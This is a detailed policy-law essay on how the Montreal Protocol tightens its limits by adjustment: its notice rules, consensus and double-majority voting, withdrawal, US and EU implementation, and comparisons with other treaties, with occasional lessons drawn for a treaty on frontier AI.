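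Commercial interests bias the industry experts on these committees, but not all in the same direction. A company that sells an old chemical wants a late deadline, while one with a patented replacement wants an early one. According to TEAP, makers of newer foam-blowing gases have expanded their capacity because they expect stricter rules to create demand. When both kinds of company are on a committee, each has a reason to challenge the other's claims about cost and timing. This works much less well for small firms and poorer countries, which have fewer experts to send and may find the favoured substitute too expensive.

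This balance disappears when none of the companies wants to answer. No producer gains from disclosing its own leaks, and rivals often can't know about them. That is roughly the situation with HFC-23. The committee that endorsed the doubts about the official data included five employees of fluorochemical companies, one of them as co-chair, so it would be unfair to conclude that industry members suppressed anything. But its meetings are closed and its drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't check how the members reached their wording.

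The parties know about the missing gas only because scientists measure the air independently of companies and government reports. A treaty can reasonably rely on industry experts to judge how fast users could give something up, as long as someone else measures whether they have. This would be harder to arrange for frontier AI, because developers hold most of the expertise and data, and outsiders have no equivalent of the atmosphere to sample.

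## Proposing a change, negotiating it and voting on it

Once a government has an assessment to rely on, paragraphs (b) to (d) of Article 2(9) govern what happens to its proposal. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the secretariat to send the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting, so the government has to submit it somewhat earlier. The 2026 Meeting of the Parties opened on 2 November, for example, so the secretariat had to send out proposals by 2 May.

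The notice period gives governments time to consult ministries and companies about a rule they will not be able to opt out of. Article 2(9) does not specify how far the final decision may depart from the proposal. The parties must be free to negotiate the numbers, but a large change can make the notice much less useful. If the secretariat circulates a proposal for a 10 per cent cut, a government that can accept that figure might send nobody to the meeting. If the others then adopt a cut of 50 per cent, the notice will have done little to help that government. A drafter could rule out any limit stricter than the strictest one circulated, though proposers would then probably open with harsher figures than they want.

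### Negotiating the text

About ten weeks after the deadline, delegates discuss the proposals at the Open-ended Working Group. Every party can attend, but the group can only forward drafts to the Meeting of the Parties, not adopt them.

If governments disagree about a draft, the co-chairs usually set up a contact group, a smaller negotiation led by one delegate from an industrial country and one from an Article 5 party. In July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a contact group led by delegates from Austria and Armenia discussed two rival drafts about illegal trade, one from African states and the other from Canada, the EU and three other industrial countries. The group went through the second draft paragraph by paragraph, but delegates were reluctant to merge the two, and both went forward to the November meeting. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties could not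 agree there either and will continue in 2027. The drafts were for an ordinary decision, not an adjustment, but a proposed adjustment goes through the same steps and can stall at the same points.

At the Meeting of the Parties, officials settle the texts in a preparatory segment, and ministers and ambassadors adopt them in a high-level segment. The two segments alternate towards the end. In November 2025, the preparatory segment finished at 12:03 a.m. on the last night and the high-level segment at 12:07 a.m., according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

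Article 2(9)(c) requires the parties to "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus". Consensus means that no party present formally objects, so a delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Proposers usually weaken the text to get that silence. At the 2025 meeting, the United States and Norway wanted the secretariat to study cheaper ways of running the treaty's meetings, but some delegates feared that developing countries would lose access. They accepted the study after the sponsors removed a reference to the format of meetings and promised that the report would not prejudge any decision. When the proposal is an adjustment, the equivalent concessions are later dates, smaller percentage cuts and exceptions.

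The parties may vote only "as a last resort", once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The article does not specify who decides when that point has come. A party that objects can always ask for another round or another year of talks, and a chair who dislikes votes has good legal grounds to agree. A clause meant for urgent cases would need a time limit on seeking consensus, such as a right to call a vote on the last day of the second meeting that considers a proposal.

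### From decision to binding rule

The depositary must send the decision to all parties "forthwith", and the adjustment enters into force six months after it does.

In practice, "forthwith" has meant ten or eleven weeks. The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, so the depositary must have notified the parties six months earlier, around 7 September 1990, ten weeks after the meeting. The 1997 adjustments, adopted by 17 September, entered into force on 5 June 1998, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997), so the notification must have gone out around 5 December. With the six-month waiting period included, both sets of adjustments therefore took more than eight months to enter into force.

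Applied to the 2026 calendar, an imaginary adjustment would have moved like this:

| Step | Fastest case | At the pace of 1990 and 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secretariat circulates the proposal | 2 May 2026 | 2 May 2026 |
| Working group discusses it | 13–17 July 2026 | 13–17 July 2026 |
| Meeting of the Parties adopts it | by 7 November 2026 | by 7 November 2026 |
| Depositary notifies the parties | within days | second half of January 2027 |
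| Adjustment enters into force | May 2027 | second half of July 2027 |

Going from new evidence to a binding rule takes about a year in the fastest ordinary case and, realistically, 14 to 15 months. Evidence that arrives on 3 May 2026 misses the deadline for proposals by a day, so the parties could not vote on a change until November 2027. The new rule would become binding sometime between May and July 2028, 24 to 27 months after the evidence appeared. If evidence is equally likely to appear at any time of year, the average wait is about 18 months in the best case and 20 or 21 months at the historical pace.

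An adjustment also usually starts to limit factories some time after it enters into force, because most limits in the Protocol apply to calendar years. An adjustment that becomes binding in July 2027 would normally first limit production in 2028.

The parties can shorten the second half of this process by writing an earlier date into the decision. Paragraph (d) would allow a date as early as the following week, although many governments would then be in breach until they changed their own regulations. The parties cannot shorten the first half, because paragraph (b) has no exception for emergencies.

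### What an extraordinary meeting could save

The parties can also meet outside the yearly cycle. Under Article 11, a Meeting of the Parties can call an extraordinary meeting, or a single party can request one. A third of the parties, now 66, must support such a request within six months.

The notice rule covers "the meeting of the Parties" at which an adjustment comes up for adoption, without distinguishing ordinary from extraordinary meetings. An extraordinary meeting therefore can't shorten the notice period, only the wait for the next yearly meeting. If the secretariat circulated a proposal in early September 2026, an extraordinary meeting in March 2027 could consider it eight months before the yearly meeting in November. The saving is largest, almost a year, when evidence arrives just too late for the yearly meeting's notice deadline.

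The parties have called such meetings more quickly than this. They met on methyl bromide exemptions in March 2004, only four months after a deadlock. But they could not have adopted an adjustment that quickly, because adjustments, unlike exemptions, require six months' notice.

Extraordinary meetings need not require much extra time or travel. The one on 14 July 2026 lasted 50 minutes and took place during the working group's week in Bangkok, when most delegations were there anyway. If the parties could also adopt adjustments during that week every year, a proposal that just missed the May deadline would wait 14 and a half months for a decision instead of 18. The gain would be modest, and the parties would lose one of the two negotiating sessions that a proposal now gets. To make the clause much faster, a drafter would have to shorten the notice period.

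### The majorities of 1987 and 1990

The 1987 rule for adjustments, like today's, required a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting. The parties in that majority also had to represent at least half of "the total consumption of the controlled substances of the Parties". Because this total included the consumption of parties that stayed away, a large consumer could help to defeat a proposal by not attending.

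Suppose the treaty has 60 parties and three of them account for 55 per cent of consumption. If the other 57 vote in favour and those three abstain, the proposal fails because its supporters represent only 45 per cent of consumption. The three could not pass a proposal on their own either, since they would need 37 other votes if every party voted. The rule gave large consumers a veto, and in the late 1980s the large consumers were industrial countries.

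The original *Montreal Protocol* also provided for a vote to block a cut. The reduction to 50 per cent of the 1986 level was to take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. This meant that opponents of the cut, rather than its supporters, would have needed to find a majority. The much stricter adjustments of 1990 replaced this schedule before opponents could try to block it.

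The London meeting of 1990 also replaced the consumption test with a double majority, which still applies. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of the London Amendment, the two-thirds majority must include a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

Developing countries had practical reasons to want the double majority. They consumed little, so a test based on consumption gave them almost no weight, however large their populations or planned refrigerator sales. Few of them had joined by then, and the industrial members could hope to reach two-thirds with only a handful of them. Yet the parties were asking them to accept limits that later decisions could tighten without their consent. They also depended on others to pay for their compliance, which gave them good reason to want a say over how fast their obligations grew. Another change made in London,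 the amendment that set up the Multilateral Fund, acknowledged that their capacity to comply "will depend upon" money and technology from the industrial countries. Decisions about the fund need the same double majority.

Delegates knew they were also setting a precedent. Anne Gallagher, who advised the Australian youth delegation in London, wrote that the meeting would set the pattern for later environmental negotiations between rich and poor countries. In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992), she treats decisions without unanimity as part of a changing idea of what it means for a state to consent.

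Under the old rule, the industrial countries' share of total consumption would have fallen as they gave up CFCs years ahead of the Article 5 parties, and the veto would have passed to the large developing consumers. States lose influence by complying early whenever a treaty weights votes by the quantity it reduces, so an AI agreement that based votes on compute would have the same problem.

The new voting rule came in an amendment, so it bound only the parties that had ratified the amendment, and in 1999 a fifth of all parties still had not. If the parties had voted on an adjustment in those years, an outvoted government could have argued that the vote had used the wrong majority rule. The parties never had to settle that question. A new treaty can avoid this problem by getting the voting rule right at the start, or by stating that any change to the rule applies to all parties at once.

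### Who could block an adjustment today

The 198 parties have 197 votes between them because the European Union is a party but has no additional vote of its own. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, the EU can vote for its members on matters within its powers, casting 27 votes, one for each member state that is a party to the treaty. It may not vote if the member states vote themselves.

About 148 parties operate under Article 5, which leaves 49 other states. If all of them voted, the numbers would be these:

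| Condition | Votes cast | Votes needed | Votes against that block it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of all parties | 197 | 132 | 66 |
| Majority of Article 5 parties | 148 | 75 | 74 |
| Majority of the other parties | 49 | 25 | 25 |

In 1990, developing countries won the condition that a proposal must also have a majority among Article 5 parties, their own group. This no longer gives them any extra power to block a proposal, because they need 74 votes to defeat it within the group but only 66 to defeat it overall. The separate majority matters only when Article 5 parties cast less than two-thirds of all votes. That was probably the case in 1990, but they now have three-quarters of the votes.

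The double majority also requires a majority of the 49 industrial states, so 25 of them can now block an adjustment that all the remaining 172 states support. The 27 EU members make up more than half of this group, so the EU can block any adjustment or supply the industrial majority by itself. If the EU and 105 Article 5 parties voted yes, an adjustment would pass even if the United States, Russia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the other 18 industrial states outside the EU all voted no.

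No Article 5 party has comparable power. China and India together have two votes, and the 54 African states would need twelve allies to block a proposal. China would be much stronger under the 1987 rule, because it is the largest consumer of HFCs and would need few partners to reach half of total consumption.

An adjustment to the HFC limits would not bind the 22 parties outside the Kigali Amendment, but they can arguably still vote on it, because Article 2(9) refers to "the Parties", which the Protocol defines as parties to the Protocol itself. If so, they hold a third of the votes needed to block an adjustment. If not, only the other 175 parties can vote, and it takes 117 votes to adopt an adjustment and 59 to block it. A treaty with optional parts should specify who votes on each part.

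All these figures assume full attendance, which never happens. Only parties "present and voting" count, and delegates also need credentials from their head of state or government or foreign minister authorising them to act. At the extraordinary meeting in July 2026, 147 parties had registered by the morning of the count, but only 90 had credentials in good order, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). The other 57 could take part "in the discussions" while they put their credentials in order. If that phrase excludes voting, as it seems to, about 60 votes would have carried a decision and 31 would have blocked it. The figures were similar in November 2025, when 97 parties had credentials in good order and 57 were admitted provisionally.

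### Has anyone ever voted?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have apparently never voted on a decision of any kind, including the adjustments from 1990 to 2018. They adopted even the 2007 adjustment, the most contested of the later ones, by consensus. Before the July 2026 meeting, Meg Seki, the head of the secretariat, hoped that the parties would not have to vote on a disputed committee seat. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that a vote "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The parties filled the seat that month without one, and the Ozone Secretariat's account of the November 2026 meeting mentions no vote and no adjustment.

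Governments have never used the majority rule in nearly four decades. Some may have given way because they knew the others could outvote them, in which case the rule worked without being used. Or they may have agreed for other reasons, and the limits would have been the same without the rule.

Sound bargaining logic supports the first reading. Suppose a tighter limit is worth 100 to the other parties together and leaves one holdout worse off by 5. If the treaty requires consensus, the holdout can demand anything up to 100 for its agreement. If the others can outvote it, but doing so would create lasting ill will that harms them by 10, they will offer it at most 10. The holdout settles for something between 5 and 10, and no vote takes place. This can happen without delegates mentioning the voting rule, as long as they know it exists.

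In the same example, the logic fails if the holdout is a large producer that would ignore the new limit or leave the treaty. If the others outvoted it, they would lose nearly the full 100, so its bargaining position is almost as good as under pure consensus. The threat of a vote is most useful against small states that produce little, whose consent matters least for protecting the ozone layer.

The dispute over the Eastern European seat on the Implementation Committee is the best recent test of how the parties behave when a vote is a real option. The committee examines cases of possible non-compliance, and the seat was vacant in November 2025. The states of the region disagreed about whether five Central Asian countries belonged to their group, and they nominated nobody. Czechia put itself forward. Russia objected, and about two dozen countries, including Germany, France and the United States,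 spoke in support of Czechia.

According to a note by the Ozone Secretariat on elections, the rules call for a secret ballot instead of election by acclamation if a party formally objects or there are more candidates than seats. The parties instead put the matter off for eight months. In July the extraordinary meeting started almost an hour late because the Eastern European group was still talking. The group then agreed on Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy, and the meeting elected the nominees by acclamation.

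This episode offers evidence for both sides. Neither Russia nor Czechia changed its position in November when faced with the prospect of a ballot, and the parties accepted a long delay to avoid a vote over a single seat. They seem unlikely to outvote someone more readily on a limit worth billions of dollars. However, they did reach agreement in the last hour before a meeting at which a ballot was the obvious alternative. The committee also needed its members before its next session, though, and that deadline would have put pressure on the group under any voting rule.

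The 1990 bargain is somewhat better evidence that the rule mattered. Developing countries worked to replace the consumption test, which they would hardly have done if they were sure that nobody would ever vote. This shows that governments took the possibility seriously then, but not that they still did in 1999 or 2007, after years without a vote.

The Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, offers a rough comparison. Its members could not agree on a voting rule, so they must decide everything by consensus, according to *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, a factsheet from the Pacific islands' environment programme (SPREP). In 2022 they still agreed to phase out more mercury products, including some fluorescent lamps. So a chemicals treaty can tighten its controls without the threat of a vote, at least when substitutes are available.

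The ozone treaty's voting rule would not have saved the main political text at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya. The climate negotiations still run on draft rules of procedure, and governments failed to agree on the text. The EU had insisted on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to adopt the text without one, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The publisher, the Third World Network, is an advocacy group that tends to side with developing countries, and the EU would no doubt describe events differently. But even on this account, if the conference had divided its members for voting as the ozone treaty does, the EU's 27 votes would have been enough to block the text.

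The majority rule has probably had a small effect, mostly by discouraging states with few allies from holding out. Nobody has shown that it changed the content of any particular adjustment. To show that, a historian would need to find a delegation that dropped its objection after someone threatened to call a vote, and published meeting reports rarely record such conversations. The parties have also let proposals with strong support fail, such as the 2004 European plan for methyl bromide. The rule would have been little help there, because the new cuts applied to Article 5 parties, which had more than enough votes to defeat the plan.

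## Making the decision binding inside each country

An adjustment binds even a party that voted against it. Lawyers justify this by consent, as they do other treaty duties, but a state that ratifies the Protocol consents in advance to limits the parties have not yet written.

The treaty also prevents governments from avoiding such a promise in the usual ways. Article 18 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* forbids reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty but excludes one of its provisions, so no government could ratify everything except the adjustment clause. Under Article 17, a country that joins late immediately takes on all the duties founding members have by then, subject to the delays that Article 5 allows developing countries. An industrial country that joined in 1997, for example, had to accept the ban on new CFCs at once.

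A party that dislikes an adjustment can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. Camenzuli calls this "extremely unusual" in *The development of international environmental law at the Multilateral Environmental Agreements' Conference*.

### Leaving the treaty

Article 19 lets a party withdraw by writing to the depositary, but only from four years after taking on the treaty's first CFC limit. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. The first limit applied to the founding industrial members from 1 July 1989, so none could give notice before July 1993 or leave before July 1994. By then, a member that had opposed the tighter schedules of 1990 and 1992 would have spent six months under the 75 per cent cut that began in January 1994.

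Nearly all parties passed the four-year mark long ago, and one year's notice is too short to make an outvoted state meet a new limit. The imaginary adjustment described above, adopted on 7 November 2026, would at the historical pace enter into force in the second half of July 2027 and first limit factories in January 2028. A party that gave notice the day after the vote would leave by about 8 November 2027, so the new rule would bind it for less than four months and it would never have to meet the new yearly limit. A drafter could prevent this by lengthening the notice period to two years, or by requiring a departing member to meet, for a fixed time, any limit adopted before it gave notice.

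A party would still give up a lot by leaving, because it can't drop one adjustment and keep the rest of the treaty. It would lose its vote and face the trade bans on states outside the Protocol, and a developing country would also lose its claim on the Multilateral Fund.

No party has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still counted all 198 in July 2026. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* (Zaelke, 2026) documents that the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. It has stayed in the ozone treaty. This is weak evidence about how an outvoted party would behave, since no party has ever been outvoted.

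*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a notice period of only four months for a treaty that caps training compute. Finke imagines a state outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would need to be free of the cap by then to stay ahead.

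A four-month notice period for withdrawal is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Finke cites. It would also undermine a clause modelled on Article 2(9)(d), because if a new cap took effect six months after notification, an outvoted member could leave before it applied. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances. A treaty that combined that restriction with a clause like Article 2(9)(d) should state that losing a vote is not an extraordinary circumstance.

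### Can a conference of states make law?

Some lawyers have objected in principle to binding states by majority. In the early 1990s Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, wanted to go further than the ozone treaty by creating an international body that could pass binding environmental rules. In *An International Regime for Environmental Protection*, he admitted to designing utopian schemes. Gelfand, in *International Environmental Legislation*, replied that "Universal consent is the essence of international law" and that governments' views had diverged too far for anything stricter.

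Later writers mostly accept that treaty conferences make law, but disagree about how to describe it. Robin Churchill and Geir Ulfstein, in *Autonomous institutional arrangements in multilateral environmental agreements* (2000), argue that these conferences differ from traditional international organisations and have powers, often innovative ones, to develop their members' duties. According to Camenzuli, the lawyer Jutta Brunnée distinguishes a conference that adopts an amendment, which makes law only indirectly because the duty arises when each state ratifies, from one that changes a technical annex without ratification, which makes law itself. Adjustments clearly belong with the annex changes. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, nevertheless argues that such innovations do not depart significantly from the principle of consent.

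Part of this dispute is about what "consent" means. Adjustments rest on consent if agreeing to a procedure counts as agreeing to its results, but not if a state must agree to each rule. For a drafter, it matters more how much of the result a state could foresee when it joined.

The ozone treaty has a fairly good defence on this point. According to the lawyer Patrick Széll, whom Camenzuli quotes, every government knew at the outset that the treaty was heading towards a full phase-out of the listed chemicals. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, likewise thinks governments accepted the clause because they knew which chemicals it covered and expected to phase them out. The timing was harder to foresee, and within five years the parties had replaced the original 50% cut with a full ban. This defence would be much weaker for a treaty whose members had not agreed where the limits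 should end up.

Gehring suspects the adjustment procedure may have gone "a step too far". The parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus, and Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied the adjustment clause. Consistent with this, *From Consent to Consultation* (Krisch 2013) finds only limited pressure on traditional treaty-making. Krisch finds that states have turned more strongly to informal institutions to act faster, often with fewer states making the decisions.

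The clause did have value in the original bargain, however. Gehring says in *International Environmental Regimes* that negotiators accepted more moderate limits in exchange for the flexible procedure. Governments that wanted deep cuts presumably agreed to 50 per cent because they expected to negotiate further cuts. If so, some of the later tightening made up for concessions that the clause had encouraged, and comparing the 1987 limits with the final ones overstates what the clause achieved.

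### What parliaments give up

A parliament votes on the treaty once and has no ratification vote on later adjustments, so every adjustment moves power within each country from parliament to the ministers who instruct the delegation. In practice, this objection is stronger than the complaint that states can be outvoted. The parties have always decided by consensus, so no government has had to obey a limit that it formally opposed to the end.

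Defenders of the clause reply that it is narrow, since the parties can't use it to add a chemical, and that parliament agreed to the clause beforehand. This is a reasonable but partial answer. Parliaments also keep some influence over domestic rules, though refusing to change those rules once an adjustment is binding could put the country in breach. They can do more in the six months after a proposal is circulated and before the meeting. A parliament worried about losing its say could require ministers to report every proposed adjustment to it within that time.

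### How an adjustment becomes American law

A refrigerant factory in Ohio has to obey American law, not the Montreal Protocol, so the US government must turn a new limit into a domestic rule. For ozone-depleting substances, it does this under the Clean Air Act, to which Congress added detailed ozone provisions in 1990.

Section 606 of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall" issue regulations with a faster schedule if any one of three conditions holds:

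- EPA finds, on current science, that a faster schedule may be necessary to protect health and the environment;
- EPA finds that substitutes make a faster schedule practicable;
- the parties modify the Protocol to include a faster schedule than the American one.

Under the last condition, which matters for adjustments, EPA must act even if it has made no finding of its own on harm or cost, but it must still publish a draft and consider comments.

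Section 606 sets no deadline for responding to a change in the Protocol. Anyone can petition EPA to act, and the agency then has 180 days to decide. If it agrees, it has a year to finish the rule. A petition filed on the day the parties adopted an adjustment might take 18 months to produce a regulation, while the 1990 adjustments entered into force in about eight months. The delay doesn't necessarily put the United States in breach, because the limits usually start some time after an adjustment enters into force. For example, the parties brought forward the cuts in HCFCs in September 2007, and EPA published its rule in mid-December 2009, about two weeks before the first new limit applied.

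The law on HFCs is weaker in this respect. Under the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, EPA must cut HFCs to 15 per cent of the baseline by 2036, as the Kigali Amendment requires. The Act says that EPA "may" adopt a faster schedule, and only in response to a petition. Nothing in it obliges EPA to act when the Protocol changes. Section 606 does, but it covers only the two classes of ozone-depleting substances.

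Congress passed the HFC law almost two years before the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment, which may explain why the law doesn't tie its limits to later adjustments under the treaty. If the parties tightened the HFC schedule by adjustment, the treaty would require the United States to make the deeper cut, but EPA would have no clear duty to impose it on companies.

### The methyl bromide lawsuit

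The leading American ruling on the parties' decisions concerns critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide. When the parties set the American amounts for 2005, they also said that governments should apply conditions from a 1997 decision. That decision allowed new production only if existing stocks could not meet the need and users had taken all feasible steps to use less.

EPA's December 2004 rule allowed as much new production as the parties' ceiling permitted. It also let users without a critical need draw on the stocks. EPA would not disclose how large the stocks were, but evidence in the case suggested that they were at least as large as the entire exemption for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA had broken the parties' conditions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which allows these exemptions only "to the extent consistent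 with the Montreal Protocol".

NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer. The judges initially dismissed the case because they considered the yearly risk to each member trivial. EPA's expert then told them that lifetime risk was the better measure and put it at 1 in 129,000. At that rate, about four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, so the judges agreed to decide the case.

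In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC, holding that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

The court was worried about the Constitution, under which Congress makes statutes and the president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty. If the yearly decisions were law, the judges reasoned, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. They avoided ruling on whether that would be unconstitutional by treating the arrangement as an "ongoing international political commitment", which governments enforce by negotiation. They compared it to an imagined treaty with Germany and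 France on saving fuel, and said that if delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think American law had changed.

The judges also reasoned that the treaty lets the parties decide how much methyl bromide to permit but does not mention conditions, so the decisions filled a gap in the text instead of interpreting it. They added that the parties had approved exemptions for 2006 without starting the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

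Duncan Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation in 2003 and 2004, criticised the ruling in a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). He had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions lacked all legal force. A decision can bind the United States towards other countries even if American courts can't enforce it, as with rulings of the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Hollis also pointed out that the parties' silence could equally mean they thought EPA had complied.

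These criticisms seem right as a matter of international law, but they might not have helped the court. In a comment on the post, the law professor John Knox noted that the Clean Air Act itself tied EPA's exemptions to the Protocol, which may have ruled out treating the decisions as binding under international law but unenforceable in US courts.

### Does the ruling reach adjustments?

The holding does not cover adjustments. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, and a concurring judge, Harry Edwards, stressed that the ruling was limited. Adjustments also have much firmer support in the texts. Article 2(9)(d) makes them binding on all parties, and section 606 sets out what EPA must do when the schedule changes. Congress also included adjustments in its definition of the Protocol. On its face, that definition covers an adjustment from the day the parties adopt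 it, but an amendment only once it is in force.

Knox asked how the court would treat a claim that EPA had failed to comply with an adjustment. The court could hardly call the adjustment a political commitment when the treaty makes it binding, but enforcing it would raise the constitutional problem the judges had wanted to avoid.

A court could probably avoid this problem by relying on section 606. Under that section, an adjustment requires EPA, an American agency, to write a regulation, and that regulation binds companies rather than the adjustment itself. EPA could often also justify the same schedule with its own findings on science or substitutes. The Controlled Substances Act works similarly. It requires the attorney general to control a drug when certain treaties oblige the United States to do so.

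Courts seem to want a basis in domestic law before they enforce an international decision. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, even though the United States had an international duty to comply. The implementing law for a new treaty should therefore name the agency that must act, and preferably give it a deadline.

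Congress can also prevent domestic law from following later changes to the treaty. After the parties agreed in 1997 that industrial countries should stop using methyl bromide by 2005, Congress ordered EPA to follow that schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and not to set a stricter one. On the natural reading, any later tightening would need a new statute. The D.C. Circuit mentions this provision only as background, but it shows that a country's implementing law may not always keep up with the treaty.

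### The European Union's rules

The European Union implements the Protocol through regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member states. In February 2024 the EU replaced its two main laws with Regulation 2024/590 on ozone-depleting substances and Regulation 2024/573 on fluorinated gases, including HFCs. The second reduces the quantity of HFCs that companies may place on the EU market to zero by 2050, while the Protocol lets industrial countries continue at 15 per cent of their baseline.

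A modest adjustment might therefore require no change for European companies. A stricter one would normally require the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, to amend the regulation, unless existing law already let the European Commission make the change.

Before a treaty body adopts a legally binding decision, the Council must settle the EU's position. The European Parliament has a right to be informed at this stage but has no vote, so the objection about parliaments applies to the EU as well.

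### How other treaties update technical rules

Most environmental treaties that can change technical annexes without ratification let each member opt out of a change. Some also protect members from having to accept a restriction while a competitor refuses it. Gehring explains that under the 1946 whaling convention, an objection by one member gives the others more time to object.

The ozone treaty is less unusual when the comparison includes weapons and drugs. The table gives the normal procedure for each treaty.

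| Treaty and what it updates | Majority needed | Can a dissenter opt out? | Time to take effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol: limits and conversion factors | Consensus, otherwise two-thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | No | Six months after notification |
| MARPOL, on pollution from ships: technical annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | Yes; objections by a third of parties, or by parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, block the change for all | Usually at least 16 months after adoption |
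| Chemical Weapons Convention: lists of chemicals | No vote of all members if none objects within 90 days to the Executive Council's recommendation; otherwise consensus or two-thirds at the conference | No | 180 days after notification |
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961): drug schedules | Simple majority of those voting in a 53-member UN commission | No, but a party can request a review | When a party receives the notification |
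| Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971): drug schedules | Two-thirds of the same commission's members | Partly; a party can refuse some controls but must apply a minimum | 180 days after notification |
| Stockholm Convention, on long-lasting pollutants: lists of chemicals | Consensus, otherwise three-quarters of parties voting | Yes, within a year; a party can also declare on joining that it must ratify each addition | One year after notification |

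Decisions under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1961 drug convention also bind members that disagree. Those decisions cover which substances belong on a list and how strictly to treat them, while an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol can set how much of a chemical each country may produce and use, year by year.

Governments do sometimes vote under these treaties. In December 2020 the UN drug commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the strictest schedule of the 1961 convention. The losing side had little reason to resist the result, because the convention lets countries keep stricter laws. In 2015 the members of the Stockholm Convention voted 94 to 2 to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, over India's opposition. The vote did not bind India, which had declared when it joined that it must ratify each addition.

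Both votes did the losing governments very little harm, which suggests that governments are readier to outvote one another when the losers can stay out or carry on as before. An opt-out may therefore be more useful than it first appears. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such opt-out, and its members added the Novichok nerve agents to its strictest list by consensus in November 2019. The change took effect in June 2020.

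## The seven rounds of adjustment from 1990 to 2018

The parties have adjusted the Protocol under Article 2(9) at seven meetings. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists fourteen texts from those meetings, because the parties usually adopt a separate one for each annex they change. Some authors count only six rounds. They may be relying on the introduction to the adjusted limits in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which omits the 2018 meeting even though the limits below it include the 2018 changes.

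| Adopted | Main changes | In force | First tighter limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London, 29 June 1990 | Main CFCs: 50% cut by 1999 becomes a ban from 2000. Halons: freeze becomes a ban from 2000 | 7 March 1991 | Halon freeze in January 1992; the first cuts, due in 1995, never applied |
| Copenhagen, 25 November 1992 | Bans move from 2000 to 1996 for CFCs and carbon tetrachloride, from 2000 to 1994 for halons, and from 2005 to 1996 for methyl chloroform | 22 September 1993 | January 1994 |
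| Vienna, 7 December 1995 | HCFCs: slightly lower cap for industrial countries; freeze in 2016 and ban in 2040 for developing countries. Methyl bromide: ban from 2010 for industrial countries, freeze from 2002 for developing ones | Mid-1996 | HCFC cap for 1996; the first methyl bromide cut, due in 2001, never applied |
| Montreal, 17 September 1997 | Methyl bromide: ban moves from 2010 to 2005 for industrial countries; new ban from 2015 for developing ones | 5 June 1998 | January 1999 |
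| Beijing, 3 December 1999 | Industrial countries must wind down the production they may still carry out for developing countries | Mid-2000 | First scheduled CFC cut in January 2003 |
| Montreal, 21 September 2007 | HCFCs: lower limit from 2010 and new production cuts for industrial countries; freeze moves from 2016 to 2013 and main phase-out from 2040 to 2030 for developing ones | 14 May 2008 | January 2010 |
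| Quito, 9 November 2018 | HCFCs: more permitted uses in industrial countries after 2020 | Mid-2019 | None |

The three mid-year dates are estimates based on the six-month rule. The other dates come from official texts, such as the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* for the 1992 round and, for the 2007 round, *Protocol van Montreal betreffende stoffen die de ozonlaag afbreken* (2008) in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty gazette.

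Secondary accounts sometimes get the dates wrong. DeSombre writes that the 1992 round cut halons to 25 per cent of the 1989 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996. The treaty text sets the halon limit at zero from January 1994, and the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), an official summary from three months after the meeting, gives the same date. DeSombre's figures match the limits for the CFCs that the London Amendment added to the treaty, so DeSombre seems to have copied the wrong line of a table.

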